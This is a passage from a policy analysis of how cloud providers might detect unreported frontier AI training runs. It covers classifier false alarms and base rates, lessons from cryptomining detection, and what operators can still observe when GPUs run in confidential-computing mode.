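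| Reinforcement learning or a chatbot | Possibly telemetry, if the provider can see both generation and updating |
| Synthetic data or other text generation | The customer's declaration |
| Which operations count toward a threshold | A definition in the rule |

A useful declaration would state which model the customer started from, which machines generate attempts or training data, and which machines update weights. The provider could check parts of it. If a customer declared a cluster as a chatbot service but it kept receiving new weights from a training cluster, the provider would have reason to ask why. Heim and colleagues recommend such follow-up when a classifier isn't confident. For synthetic data, the provider could do little more than check that the declared machines had enough capacity to generate the declared amount of text.

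## Which harmless workloads look like frontier training, and how many false alarms follow?

A provider that suspects a customer of an unreported training run can be wrong in two ways. The machines may not be training at all, or they may be training models far too small for the reporting rule to apply. A better classifier can prevent the first mistake, for example by recognizing a climate simulation, but not the second, because a small developer's machines are training.

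### Simulations, hardware tests and rendering

Climate simulations can use as many chips as frontier training runs. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, simulated the atmosphere, land and ocean on 20,480 GPUs of JUPITER, a German supercomputer. They also cite SCREAM, an atmosphere model that ran on 32,768 GPUs. The JUPITER simulation covers 145.7 days of climate per day of computing, so simulating thirty years would take 75 days. JUPITER's GPUs are from the same generation as the H100, and at their full 16-bit rate, 20,480 of them could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in that time. A provider therefore couldn't rule out a reportable training run from the bill alone.

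The timing could match too. The atmosphere and ocean exchange energy, water and carbon every ten simulated minutes, or about every four seconds at this speed. Steps in a large training run can take about as long. If the GPUs pause for each exchange, a power meter might show a similar rhythm.

Chip counters should distinguish the simulation from training. Memory speed limits the simulation, so the tensor cores probably do little. Each GPU running the atmosphere model exchanges boundary data with particular partners, whereas training combines gradients across all copies of a neural network. The ocean model needs communication across the whole machine, but it runs on the nodes' CPUs, which are therefore unusually busy.

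Physics simulations can also fill a large machine's memory and network. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes a program that reaches its limit on JUPITER at 50 qubits, because each additional qubit doubles the memory it needs. The program moves data between nodes, as training does, but also between each GPU's memory and the CPU's slower memory.

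Number formats are another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that low-precision numbers may be more common in AI than in other work, though they are unlikely to separate training from inference reliably. Hardware tests can also use low-precision numbers. When Konishi and colleagues tested their 800-GPU cluster, one benchmark used 64-bit arithmetic on 784 GPUs for 389 seconds, but another used 8-bit numbers on 768 GPUs. The 8-bit benchmark reached 443 trillion operations per second on each GPU, more than an H100 achieves in training at 34% of its 16-bit peak.

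In chip counter data, the 8-bit test might look like an unusually efficient training run. But its problem size implies that it took less than a minute and about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, five million times fewer than 10^26. Providers can also use duration to avoid false alarms from acceptance tests that train a real model for a few minutes, which no classifier could distinguish from the start of a longer run.

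Rendering can keep thousands of GPUs busy for weeks, but the frames of a film don't depend on one another, so the servers need to exchange little data. Network records should therefore be enough to distinguish most rendering jobs from training. There is little evidence on whether chip counters can do the same. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 runs of rendering or video processing, all on single machines, and they report one combined false-positive rate for all non-training work.

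### Inference that runs in step

Large batches of inference are harder to distinguish from training because reading prompts also uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily. In Rahman and Tajdari's measurements on an H100, prompt reading with 32-bit numbers had almost exactly the same arithmetic intensity as training.

Kimpson and colleagues name two ordinary workloads that might also have a training-like rhythm: a group of servers that only reads prompts under steady demand, and offline work such as evaluating a model on a large set of questions. Both repeat forward passes in step. Rewriting documents into 67 billion tokens of training text, as mentioned earlier, is also offline work. With a model of one trillion active parameters, it would occupy 1,000 H100s for four or five days at 34% of peak speed.

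These jobs don't share gradients, update an optimizer or save checkpoints. A provider that can see storage writes and traffic between servers is therefore more likely to recognize that they aren't training than one that can see only power use.

Kimpson and colleagues tested how far power alone can go. They built three decision rules that separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, and set each to give false alarms on 1% of inference recordings. They then tried five loads that don't train a model:

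- a program that performs complete training steps but discards the updates
- a program that only calculates gradients
- a non-AI program with a training-like cycle
- a power controller that switches up and down every 2.5 seconds
- an inference service whose requests arrive in regular waves

Every rule classified at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Kimpson and colleagues designed these loads to resemble training, so 97% isn't an estimate of how often real data centers would cause false alarms. The result does show that a low false-alarm rate on one kind of inference can't be assumed to hold for untested loads. If two loads draw power in the same pattern, no analysis of the power readings can tell them apart.

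Some rhythms come from the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues found that power management on a single A100 produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate cards aren't synchronized. Researchers searching for gravitational waves keep lists of known instrument signals and discard anything that matches, and an inspector could keep a similar list for each data center.

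### Real training that is too small to report

Scientists also train AI models on very large machines. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes training an atmospheric model with about 2.4 billion parameters on JUPITER, where the team had access to about 5,200 nodes with four GPUs each. *AERIS* (2025) reports measurements from training another weather model on Aurora, a US supercomputer with 10,624 nodes of six GPUs each.

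A classifier should label both as training. Their checkpoint sizes would show the difference in scale. At 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the 2.4-billion-parameter model would be about 30 GB, compared with 1,295 GB for Solar Open. By the usual rule, that smaller model would have to process 7 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 470 times as many as Apertus did.

Checkpoint size can make a recommendation model, which chooses the ads or videos a user sees, look like a frontier language model. Much of a recommendation model typically consists of huge tables with entries for users and items, and each training example involves only a few entries. Its checkpoints can therefore be as large as a frontier language model's, even though training it takes far less arithmetic. Training also involves sharing gradients and may last for months. Low tensor activity and a steady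 supply of new user data would help a provider recognize a recommendation model.

A large reservation may also contain many small experiments. *BootSeer* reports more than 28,000 jobs in one week on a single cluster, which together requested over 700,000 GPUs, an average of about 25 per job. Konishi and colleagues planned their 800-GPU cluster around continuing to train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 300 billion tokens within four months. That run takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations, but at 34% of peak speed the cluster could perform more than 20 times that number in four months. The rest of the capacity was for overlapping runs and experiments. Providers can use flow records to tell such jobs apart.

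Failed runs also complicate the count. A provider has to add up the pieces of an interrupted run, but it shouldn't count an abandoned run toward the one that replaced it. Suppose a developer gives up on a model after 4 × 10^25 operations and then trains another from scratch with 7 × 10^25. The machines have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither model took 10^26. The European Commission allows developers to leave out the failed run, but a provider could do so only if it knew whether the later job loaded the earlier one's checkpoint.

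### Ten runs among a thousand allocations

Suppose a provider has 1,000 large allocations, of which 10 are reportable training runs. Assume for now that the other 990 aren't training at all. If Rahman and Tajdari's recall of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06% held for whole allocations instead of 30-second windows, the provider would get:

- correct flags: 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10
- false alarms: 990 × 3.06% ≈ 30

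Only a quarter of the 40 flags would be right. Yet Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.39%, meaning that almost all the windows their classifier flagged were training. Both results follow from the same formula:

precision = recall × share ÷ (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Here "share" is the fraction of cases that the classifier should flag. The published rates imply that training made up about 54% of the windows in the experiment. Other test sets have a similar balance. For example, 55% of Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings were of training.

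| Share of cases to flag | Precision |
|---|---|
| 54%, as in the experiment | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1%, as in the example | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

For 90% of the flags to be right in the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Real allocations would produce more false alarms, because many of the 990 would be ordinary training. If 300 of them were, the classifier would correctly label about 297 as training, and the provider would have around 330 flags for 10 reportable runs. Even a perfect classifier would flag all 300, since they are training runs.

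Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. In the example, that rate would misclassify about 50 of the 990 customers.

### Why watching longer may not help

Waiting for repeated flags removes occasional errors. Kimpson's monitor, for instance, raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more false flags in five windows would be 0.03%.

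But errors from the same job are rarely independent, because a workload that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. A false-positive rate per window doesn't show whether the errors are spread across all jobs or concentrated in a few. If they are concentrated, the 30 false alarms would remain however long the provider watched.

Kimpson reports that a classifier trained on labeled examples wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of windows of text generation. If the errors had been independent, the three-of-five rule should have produced about 0.06 alarms in the 28-minute test, but it produced three. Each five-second window overlapped the next by four seconds, which explains at least part of the gap.

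Kimpson and colleagues kept false alarms rare over simulated days, but they caution that a persistent background at a real site could make errors more alike. A provider should therefore measure false alarms per job, across jobs from many customers.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each window a probability of training, and the user decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. They expect a regulator to choose a low threshold so as to miss nothing, and a provider to choose a higher one so as not to bother legitimate customers. If the probability is accurate, the best threshold depends on the costs:

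threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed run)

If missing a frontier training run is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should act once the probability that a workload is such a run reaches 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the probability reaches 50%.

Before using this formula, the provider has to adjust the classifier's probability for how common reportable runs are among its own customers. If the classifier assumes that reportable runs make up half of all cases, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of only about 8% when they make up 1 in 100.

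### From a flag to a question

Size is the best initial filter. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first list the hardware configurations that can train a frontier model efficiently and ignore all others. The provider would then verify the identity of customers who have such hardware, ask what they intend to run, check their answers with a classifier, and follow up on doubtful cases.

Suppose a size filter reduces the 1,000 allocations to 60: the 10 reportable runs, 20 groups of smaller training jobs and 30 other workloads. The classifier would flag about 31 of them. If network records then showed that 15 of the 20 groups were small, separate jobs, about 16 customers would remain, 10 of them with reportable runs. In this invented example, the order matters because the filter removes most small training jobs, which the classifier can't do, and leaves fewer customers to examine closely.

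Declarations give the provider something specific to check. A declared climate simulation, for example, should leave the tensor cores mostly idle and keep the main processors busy. But honest declarations also make the remaining search harder. If nine of the ten developers declare their runs, the provider is looking for one run among 991 allocations, and without a size filter only about 3% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

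A second signal helps most when it measures something different from the first. Suppose storage records confirm 95% of the real runs but also 10% of the false alarms in the original example. Requiring that confirmation would reduce the 30 false alarms to three but miss about one real run in twenty. A power meter would add less to a classifier that already relies on the chip's power readings, because the same workload could cause errors in both.

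After these checks, the provider can ask the customer about the alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The customer may have made a mistake in its declaration or changed its plans for a good reason.

### Who pays for over-flagging?

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, would rather inspect too many customers than miss a dangerous training run. They suggest flagging workloads of about 10^24 operations or more as possible training. This is a hundredth of the former US reporting threshold, so the parts of a divided run would still be flagged. They argue that false alarms are a minor problem because only a few providers and companies can afford frontier training.

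That argument is much weaker at 10^24 operations than at 10^26. About 380 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 90 days at 34% of peak speed, and many companies can afford that. Konishi and colleagues' cluster would reach 10^24 operations in 43 days, although its largest planned run needed only an eighth as many. The climate simulation on JUPITER would reach it in less than two days if the provider assumed the same utilization.

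False alarms also burden people other than those who benefit from catching a dangerous run. A wrongly flagged customer may have to explain confidential work or wait while someone checks it. The provider pays staff to investigate and may lose the customer to a competitor that asks fewer questions. A regulator that receives hundreds of mistaken reports has less time for the serious ones.

Seferis and Fist's preference makes most sense for checks that place no burden on the customer, such as comparing a bill with existing network records. Their paper also mentions inspection by a regulator as a possible next step, and the warning in Heim and colleagues' paper, which Fist co-wrote, matters more there. A provider could use a low threshold for its own checks, a higher one for questioning a customer, and the highest for reporting a customer to the government.

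## What does the detection of cryptocurrency mining show?

Cloud providers already automatically scan many customers' machines for cryptocurrency mining and act on what they find. Miners repeat a calculation, called the proof of work, until a result solves a puzzle, and the currency's network rewards them with new coins. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that mining on cloud CPUs or GPUs isn't profitable for anyone who pays for them. Miners therefore break into other customers' accounts or abuse free trials.

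The bill usually goes to the customer whose account the miner has taken over. In attacks Microsoft observed, fees exceeded $300,000, while AWS gives a range of hundreds to thousands of dollars. If the customer bought through a reseller, Microsoft holds the reseller responsible for fraudulent purchases and unpaid bills. The provider can also lose money when miners use free trials or never pay.

Recent figures on the scale of mining are scarce. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a 2021 finding that attackers used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) classifies intrusions on several clouds by the attackers' goals, with data theft accounting for 73% and no separate category for mining. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that mining has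 declined.

Miners are still active. The same report describes attackers installing mining software within about 48 hours after a flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025, and used login details stolen from many customers. The miners were running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access. The intruder also set up 14 groups of machines, each able to grow to 999 machines.

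### The signs providers look for

Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares the rewards, so their machines have to contact the pool's servers. AWS's threat detection service, GuardDuty, checks network flow records and DNS records for addresses linked to cryptocurrency, according to *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*. DNS records show which internet names a machine has looked up. A match produces a high-severity alert by default, but it doesn't prove mining, because other blockchain software can contact the same addresses. AWS advises customers with a legitimate use to suppress the alert for the machines involved.

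Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes similar checks, and Microsoft has an alert based on DNS records. All of these checks use metadata.

A sudden increase in the number of machines is another sign. In one case Microsoft describes, an intruder created GPU machines in one region after another within three hours. The accounts involved had never created machines, and the customer had never used GPUs. Intruders sometimes raise a customer's quota up to a month before they use it, so Microsoft's investigators look for quota increases early on. Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure VM extensions* also lists an alert for suspicious installations of GPU drivers, which Microsoft detects from the log of management commands.

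Google also looks inside running virtual machines. Its scanner works from the hypervisor, so customers don't have to install anything and their machines don't pause. According to Google Cloud, it scans each machine right after it is created and then every 30 minutes. The scanner examines program names, the processor time each program uses, the CPU's performance counters, and the contents of memory. It raises an alert if the memory matches a known mining program or contains a pattern typical of mining, such as a constant from a proof-of-work calculation.

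The scanner inspects content, even though Google describes it as taking in "metadata from VM guest memory". It has to read the customer's memory to obtain that metadata, so it can't scan Google's confidential virtual machines, whose memory is encrypted.

AWS's Nitro hosts don't allow such memory scans, so GuardDuty needs an agent inside the customer's system to look for mining programs. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types*, Runtime Monitoring generates alerts from operating-system-level behavior.

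| Sign of mining | Metadata or content? | What switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a mining pool | Metadata | AWS: the customer enables GuardDuty. Google: a Premium or Enterprise security plan, plus DNS logging for checks on names |
| Unusual creation of machines or installation of GPU drivers | Metadata | Microsoft: its security products for customers |
| Unusual increase in use | Metadata | Microsoft: sends alerts to resellers by default |
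| CPU counters and memory contents | Counters are metadata, memory is content | Google: automatic with the Premium plan, but the customer can switch it off |
| Mining programs seen by an agent | Content | AWS: the customer enables Runtime Monitoring |

Google has become more willing to scan by default. It left the memory scanner off at launch to avoid false alarms, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Microsoft made a similar change to its reseller alerts, which it has sent since December 2021, at first only to resellers who asked for them.

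### What happens after an alert

The customer usually has to deal with the alert. Google sends a finding to the customer's security staff, who investigate and stop the mining. AWS recommends that customers automate their response, for example with a small program that runs whenever GuardDuty detects mining. Google also gives customers a reason to keep its detectors on, because its Cryptomining Protection Program accepts only organizations that enable them for all their projects and name a security contact.

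Microsoft expects resellers to find out whether the activity is legitimate, suspend the subscription if necessary, and report the result to Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, the company may also disable a high-risk subscription immediately, so a provider can act on an alert before anyone has finished investigating it.

Providers can also compare customers' accounts and find patterns that a single customer could miss. AWS recognized the November 2025 campaign when its engineers saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, each of which showed only part of the campaign.

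### Experiments with counters and magnetic fields

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tested whether a CPU's performance counters could reveal mining without a list of known programs or addresses. On two laptops, they recorded miners for 11 cryptocurrencies, as well as 11 other tasks, including video calls, games, 3D rendering and a molecular simulation. Each 30-second recording covered 28 kinds of events, such as failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory, with ten readings a second.

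A random forest separated mining from other work with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings worked almost as well. The classifier also identified the currency being mined about 99% of the time. When Gangwal and colleagues tested it on Bitcoin mining programs that weren't in its training data, accuracy stayed above 99%, because every Bitcoin miner has to perform the same calculation.

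Gangwal and colleagues tested their classifier in much easier conditions than a cloud's. They recorded each program separately, after it had finished starting up, and restarted the laptop between recordings. The same 11 harmless tasks appeared in the training and test data, so the scores don't show how often the classifier would mistake an unfamiliar program for a miner. The signatures also didn't carry over from one CPU model to another. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had the same problem with GPU models when it was trained on only one, but training it on eight largely fixed this.

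According to Gargiulo and Kulp, *MagTracer* (Xiao et al., 2023) instead detects hidden mining from the magnetic field that leaks from a GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp use a closely related method to recognize training.

Gangwal and colleagues expected miners not to disguise their work, because that would slow the mining and reduce profit. This reasoning is less convincing for miners on stolen machines, who pay nothing for the extra hours and may earn more by staying undetected longer. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) also notes that miners can change their behavior to mislead detectors that rely on performance readings.

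Google, AWS and Microsoft don't appear to publish false-positive rates for their mining alerts. Microsoft collects labels from resellers, who mark each alert "legitimate", "fraud" or "ignore". But "legitimate" covers both activity the customer expected and false alarms, so the labels alone don't give a false-positive rate.

### Would the same methods work for training?

Mining detection is good evidence that a provider can classify workloads across a fleet. A machine that Google scans every 30 minutes would be scanned about 4,300 times during a 90-day training run. Kelly Bissell, Microsoft's head of fraud, said on the company's security podcast (*Microsoft’s CVP of Fraud on Combating Ecosystem Abuse*, 2025) that miners on Azure used to run for weeks or months, but the company now detects them almost immediately. Bissell gave no detection rate, but the change suggests that providers can improve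 detection quickly when they have a reason to.

The most reliable signs of mining have no equivalent in AI training. Miners have to contact a pool, whereas a training cluster can run for weeks with little internet traffic. Mining also uses a limited number of proof-of-work calculations, whose designs are public. A memory scanner could look for PyTorch or other common AI software, but many customers use the same software for inference and fine-tuning. Google's documentation lists CPU counters but no GPU counters, and a scan of the CPU side of the machine may reveal little about what the GPU is calculating.

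Sudden growth is also more useful for finding miners than for finding large training runs. An intruder who creates hundreds of GPU machines in an afternoon is doing something the account's owner has never done. A large training run is rarely as unexpected, because the developer has usually reserved the machines in advance.

A mining alert is also easier to act on than a training alert. Hardly any customers want mining on their machines, so a correct alert almost certainly means there is a problem, even on a single machine. After a correct training alert, the provider still has to estimate the size of the run.

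The customer's role is different too. A company whose account has been stolen wants the provider to find the miner, so it has good reason to pay for a security plan, install an agent and allow a memory scan. A developer hiding a training run would refuse all three. To detect such a developer, a provider could most easily use the methods in the table that rely on its own network, usage and management records, because they don't require the developer's help. Those records are less specific than a memory scan.

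Large training runs are in some ways easier to detect than cryptocurrency mining. A miner can do damage within minutes and can use small machines scattered across many accounts. A training run of 10^26 operations lasts for months. It would cost about $165 million on H100s at $2 an hour, around 550 times the $300,000 in fees that Microsoft reported. The provider has few customers of that size, so its staff can examine each one.

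Disguising a workload also costs more for a developer that pays for its machines than for a miner using stolen ones. If the disguise slowed a large run by the 28–69% that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on a single GPU, the cost would rise from $165 million to between $230 million and $540 million. The miner would lose some income but wouldn't pay a higher bill.

### Permission and incentives

Microsoft used to allow mining on Azure. Besides using better detectors, it now forbids mining unless the customer has approval. Bissell said Microsoft changed the policy to "have the authority to do detection and prevention". Without such a rule, a provider that detected mining would still have to find out whether the customer wanted it.

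A rule on training could work more like AWS's approval process for mining. AWS requires written permission and asks applicants for their purpose, the number of machines, their plans for the infrastructure and an emergency contact. It then monitors approved miners, partly to check that they keep to the agreed setup. Providers could use a similar process to collect the declarations that Heim and colleagues suggest, without forbidding training.

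Providers have less reason to enforce such a rule than to stop miners, though. Stopping a miner protects a provider's customers and revenue, while questioning an AI developer risks losing a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor. A legal requirement that applied to all large providers would remove much of that risk.

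## What can the operator still see under confidential computing?

Google's mining scanner can't examine confidential virtual machines, because the processor encrypts their memory. NVIDIA extended this kind of protection to GPUs with the H100. A developer could use this protection to train a model on rented servers without the provider being able to read the code, data or weights. The provider would still know who the customer was, how many machines it rented and for how long, and could still measure the machines' power use and the traffic between them. It would mainly lose the detailed readings from inside the GPU.

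### How the protection works

A GPU can't protect a workload on its own. The server's main processor also has to support confidential virtual machines, through either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the manufacturer's description of how the two parts work together. It leaves out many details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed some of them by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver. The two accounts give roughly these steps:

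1. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The provider starts a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. The hypervisor never has the key. The GPU's driver runs inside this machine.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in total on an H100.
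4. The GPU blocks the host from reading its protected memory and most of its control registers.
5. The customer requests attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software are running. The GPU signs its report with a key that depends on a secret built into the chip at the factory. The report contains hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the GPU's firmware and settings, and the customer compares them with NVIDIA's reference values.
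6. If they match, the customer allows the GPU to accept work. The driver encrypts data and places it in memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its protected memory.
7. When the customer has finished, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

Data inside the GPU is unencrypted because the chip couldn't calculate with it otherwise. Only the firewall from step 4 keeps the host out. Gu and colleagues tested this firewall by reading an H100's entire register space from the host, about 4.2 million fields. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. NVIDIA hasn't published what those fields contain.

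The GPU's report doesn't cover the customer's own software, so the main processor signs a second report on what the virtual machine loaded when it started. The customer also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the GPU's certificates are still valid, so NVIDIA could in principle learn when a particular GPU starts confidential work.

### What disappears and what remains

| Information | Can the provider still get it? |
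|---|---|
| Code, training data, weights and prompts | No |
| Customer's identity, number of machines, rental dates | Yes, from its own records |
| Performance counters on the GPU | No, and the customer can't either |
| Basic NVML readings, such as power and "GPU utilization" | Only if the customer passes them on |
| GPU power and temperature from the management controller | Unclear |
| Power of the server or rack | Yes |
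| Network and storage traffic | Volume, timing and addresses, but not contents |

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA turns off the performance counters that developers' profiling tools use, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. These counters probably include tensor activity, which a provider would need to estimate how much arithmetic the chip does. A customer can turn the counters back on in a debugging mode, but a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

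Some of the simpler NVML readings are still available under confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report power and utilization for B200s in confidential mode in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They presumably took the readings inside the virtual machine, where the driver runs. As under ordinary passthrough, the provider can't read NVML directly, and NVIDIA (2025) tells providers in its operations guide not to install the driver on the host. With a customer's permission, an agent could still send the provider these readings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier might also work if all nine of its counters are available.

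The readings can be misleading. Asad and Grunseid found that after an earlier test, a GPU could report 100% utilization while working more slowly than usual. They had to reboot it to get reliable measurements.

It is less clear what the management controller can still report. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode limits the controller's access to the GPU to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". A health report would probably include temperature, which the server needs to control its cooling, and may also include power. Tensor activity and NVLink traffic describe the workload rather than the card's health, so the controller presumably can't report them. If so, confidential mode could remove much of the visibility that providers have gained on the newest hardware.

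A power meter in the rack works independently of the GPU, and confidential mode barely changes the power a well-configured GPU draws. When Asad and Grunseid ran a language model with 64 requests at a time, a B200 drew 712 watts in confidential mode and 728 in ordinary mode. But with a different model and serving software not adapted to confidential mode, the GPU spent more time waiting in that mode, and its power fell from 687 to 543 watts. A classifier trained only on data from ordinary machines may therefore need new examples before a provider can trust it on confidential ones.

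Confidential computing could make training easier to see on a power meter. In one test on eight B200s, it lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and all the extra time went into communication between the GPUs. The dips in power at each step might therefore last longer.

The customer has to encrypt its traffic before it leaves the virtual machine, but network switches still need to read the destination address to deliver it. Flow records would therefore still show which servers exchange data, when and how much, although they might no longer distinguish the individual GPUs in a server. Encryption also hardly changes the size of a stored file, so the provider could still estimate a model's size from its checkpoints.

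The provider can also stop a workload at any time by disconnecting the machine's power or network, because NVIDIA's protection covers secrecy and tampering but not availability.

### Accidental leaks

Confidential mode doesn't hide everything it is meant to. Gu and colleagues found that some information attached to encrypted messages between the main processor and the GPU was still readable, and that the duration of some transfers could reveal their size. Other leaks come from hardware that customers share. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that one customer could estimate the length of a language model's answers on a neighboring GPU because both GPUs used the same server memory. The paper demonstrates the leak between processes, containers and user accounts.

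Leaks like these would be a poor basis for routine oversight because manufacturers and operators try to close them. Gu and colleagues reported theirs to NVIDIA and suggested fixes, and Song and colleagues describe two defenses that made their method no better than guessing. A leak can also disappear when a customer changes its software. Song and colleagues' method, for example, didn't work on a production serving system that moved data in short bursts.

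A provider that exploited a leak in confidential computing would break the promise it sold to its customers, and it would have a reason to leave open a weakness that thieves could use. Using bills, power meters and flow records raises neither problem, because confidential computing was never meant to hide what they measure.

### From one server to thousands

NVIDIA's protection started with single GPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, except on certain Hopper servers, where one virtual machine could use all eight. In that mode, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic, and Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight protected B200s in June 2026. NVIDIA has also tested confidential inference on B300 servers with a 397-billion-parameter model.

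A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 4,800 servers with eight H100s each. Every server would have its own confidential virtual machine, keys and attestation reports. Software could probably manage these automatically, but moving data between the servers is harder. Network cards in training clusters normally read GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor on both servers.

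This detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB per second, depending on the test, on the encrypted connection between a B200 and the main processor. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU needed less than a tenth of a second to send its 4.4 GB of gradients. At the measured speeds, just getting them out of the GPU would take 0.4 to 1.3 seconds. The customer could hide some of this delay by computing at the same time. The provider would see the exchange as a longer burst of traffic, which might be easier to find in flow records.

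A newer standard, TDISP, could remove the detour by letting a virtual machine treat devices such as GPUs and network cards as part of its protected area. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that their system didn't yet have the necessary hardware and driver support.

Information on which clouds offer the protection is incomplete. *PipeLLM* (2024) names Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as providers of confidential virtual machines, but not specifically of machines with protected GPUs. NVIDIA supports the eight-GPU Hopper mode on Azure's hypervisor and on KVM, an open-source hypervisor. That makes the mode technically possible on many clouds, but it doesn't show that customers can rent it there, let alone on thousands of linked servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a related design, which runs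 containers on protected GPUs, describe the intended users as organizations in regulated industries.

Probably no one has trained a frontier model under confidential computing so far. Asad and Grunseid tested training on eight GPUs and didn't measure it across several servers.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid compared confidential and ordinary runs on the same server. They work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published unfavorable ones.

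| Workload on B200s | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% lower output in most tests |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% lower output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of about 2,000 tokens | About 3% lower output |
| Inference on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% lower output |
| Training on eight GPUs, conventional model, 16-bit | Steps take 13% longer |
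| Training on eight GPUs, conventional model, 8-bit | Steps take 24% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, mixture-of-experts model | Steps take 11% longer |

Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic itself, but it adds delays when data or commands cross a protected boundary. For example, starting a program on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. That is negligible for a long calculation, but it adds more than two milliseconds per token when serving software starts 185 small programs for each one. Developers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the programs. The slowdown from encrypted NVLink is harder to avoid. It reduces the speed of exchanges between GPUs by 10–18%, and training depends heavily on those exchanges.

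With the same 13% overhead, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $186 million instead of $165 million. Slower traffic between servers would probably raise the cost further. The run would also use more machine-hours for the same arithmetic, so a provider that assumed the usual utilization would overestimate the number of operations.

Confidential mode would cost a developer trying to hide a training run less than the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested. But it mainly hides the model and the counters, whereas a disguise changes the power readings. The developer would still have an unusually large bill and a cluster whose servers exchanged data at every training step.

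### Proving a fact without revealing the workload

Confidential computing could also let providers learn things they can't find out today. Heim and colleagues suggest that, after further research, customers might use it to prove which kind of training data they used or whether they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else about the model.

A customer might prove the size of a training run to the provider without revealing the model or its data. The customer and the provider agree on a small monitoring program, and both inspect its code. The customer's virtual machine starts with this program installed, and the main processor signs a hash of the loaded software. The program then counts the operations the job performs and signs the total with a key that never leaves the virtual machine. The provider checks both signatures to verify the total.

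Only the first parts of this process exist as working products:

| What the customer wants to prove | Status |
|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware | Available today |
| The virtual machine started with particular software | Available today |
| The job stayed below a certain number of operations | Proposed |
| The training data excluded a certain type of material | Proposed |

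Attestation shows only what a virtual machine loaded at the start. A customer could load another program later, so a monitor would have to control or record everything that reaches the GPU. It would also have to count operations in software, because confidential mode turns off the counters that could have been used to check the total. For a large run, it would have to combine the totals from thousands of servers.

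A simpler proof might help customers whom a classifier has wrongly flagged for training models. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a publicly known serving program that can't train a model. If its virtual machines start from a fixed image that contains only this program and can't load another, attestation could support the company's claim that the machines aren't training. The provider wouldn't need to see the company's model or its users' questions. But most AI companies change their software often and would need a new approved image each time.

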